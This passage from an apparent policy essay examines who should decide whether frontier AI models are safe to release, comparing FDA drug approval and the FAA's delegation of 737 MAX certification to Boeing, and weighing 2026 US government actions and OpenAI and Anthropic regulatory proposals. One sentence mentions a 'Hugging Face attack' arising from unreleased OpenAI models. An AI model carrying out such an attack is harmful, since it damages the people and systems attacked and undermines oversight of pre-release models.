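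Regulators are also biased towards caution. If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, newspapers will name the victims, but nobody can identify the patients who died waiting for a drug that worked. An AI regulator would probably be cautious for the same reason. That caution may be right for models that could cause a catastrophe, but it would be wasted on a slightly better spreadsheet assistant.

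### The aircraft regulator that let Boeing check itself

A public authority can have the legal power to decide and still end up leaving the decision to the company. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design. It has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to judge on its behalf whether parts of a design meet the rules. Boeing hired and paid the employees who did this for its aircraft. The reasoning was that Boeing knew its aircraft best, which is the same argument an AI company makes for judging its own system.

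Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a new system called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes, the sensor it was using gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots struggled to pull it up.

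In 2019, a panel of experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. Boeing had first presented MCAS as a minor addition that would rarely activate, and later made it much more powerful. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

The transportation committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had considered the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of these authorised employees who replied reported feeling undue pressure.

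Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. The agency may not delegate some findings about new and critical features until it has checked the assumptions behind them, including how quickly pilots will react. The law also penalises managers who interfere with the employees acting for the FAA. Congress kept delegation because the FAA still needed Boeing's engineers. In 2019 the agency had taken over the final check on each new MAX before delivery, and in September 2025 it handed some of those checks back to Boeing.

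As for accountability, Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. A jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged.

The crashes are a warning for any AI regulator that depends on developers for its expertise. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, would develop its methods together with the companies it evaluates. That is understandable when the companies have most of the experts, but an authority that learns what to look for from the company it is judging may overlook the same problems the company does. The EU's notified bodies are at least separate firms, whereas Boeing's representatives were Boeing's own staff.

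### Whether the United States now licenses AI models

In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI that Khan describes as "voluntary preclearance". Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the order called for a framework under which the government could see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

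On 12 June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. One objection is that a licence is a permission the law requires in advance, and no law requires a company to get one before releasing an AI model. But few companies would now dare to release a model without asking. A developer that has watched the government remove a competitor's best products will want to know what officials think before it launches, and will probably wait if they seem unhappy.

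The second view describes developers' incentives better, but "licensing" makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. A company that applies for a licence normally knows the criteria, gets reasons for a refusal and can appeal. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders therefore cannot check what evidence the government uses or how much risk it accepts, and a developer may be able to show them who made the decision but not what it was about.

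The Commerce Department's action shows that governments can act quickly. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complains that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to change completely. That is a fair complaint about making laws, but an official who already has the power to stop a product can use it in a day. Careful review takes longer, and an order issued without it may be as badly founded as a rushed launch.

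### Amodei's proposal and its critics

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for a larger government role, but they disagree about whether the government should be able to block a release. Under OpenAI's June blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate the strongest models before release but could not block them, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan observes that the requirement would therefore bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to meet its deadlines. Anthropic's framework, which followed eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. Anthropic modelled this approach on the FAA.

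*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The government could block training that was too risky. Amodei opposes a general pause, but a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

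Under the proposal, the developer produces a risk assessment, outsiders test it, and the government can refuse. The proposal also covers training, which matters because the Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly argues that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any large reinforcement learning run.

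David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is that large companies favour rules they can afford and smaller rivals can't. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's blueprint, where audits and evaluations could make it expensive for a start-up to enter the top tier. Applying the rules only above a high threshold would help, because a company that can train a frontier model can probably pay for an evaluation. But if the threshold stayed fixed while training became cheaper, the rules would gradually cover smaller firms.

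Karpf objected to Amodei's September essay, agreeing that the industry needs regulation but asking why a company that is winning the race should help set its pace. When Karpf wrote, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was doing better than OpenAI. That is a reason to examine Anthropic's proposals closely, particularly on who writes the tests, but not to reject a power to block releases, since the power would apply to Anthropic too.

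Another objection, suggested by the events of June, is that a government with the power to block dangerous models could also block a model because it dislikes the company. Drug law limits this risk by requiring evidence and reasons that a court can review. Amodei's plan would need similar limits, which would protect developers better than another promise that the process is voluntary.

### When nobody decides

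The safety decision is most clearly separate from the evidence when the decision-maker can demand more evidence, can refuse approval, and must put its name to the decision. The FDA meets all three conditions. OpenAI's committee meets the first two, but the public seldom learns what it decided. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it had delegated so much of the checking that refusal was unlikely. A private certifier that writes the detailed criteria, runs the tests and issues the certificate both produces the evidence and makes the decision.

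An obvious compromise is to require both the company and an authority to agree that a model is safe. Suppose the company wrongly passes 10% of dangerous models and the authority wrongly passes 20%. If they make their mistakes independently, only 2% of dangerous models get past both. But if the authority relies entirely on the company's tests, it will tend to miss the same models, and the figure could be close to 10%. Requiring both to agree also blocks more safe models. If each independently refuses 10% of them, together they refuse 19%. Adding a second decision-maker justifies those extra refusals only if it has its own evidence, or at least its own people to examine the company's.

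Two decision-makers can also be worse than one. A company that expects the government to catch serious problems may look less hard for them, while an official who knows that the company has hundreds of engineers may assume that they have already checked. Outside evaluators can unintentionally add to the confusion when the company cites their tests, the authority sees that experts were involved, and the evaluators believe that somebody else is judging the risk. To avoid this, one named person or body should have to state that the remaining risk is acceptable for a given use, and why. Others can still have a veto, but not using it should not count as making that statement.

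The law also has to specify what happens if the public authority doesn't answer in time. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Under a similar US rule for drugs, thalidomide would have gone on sale if Kelsey had stopped asking for more evidence.
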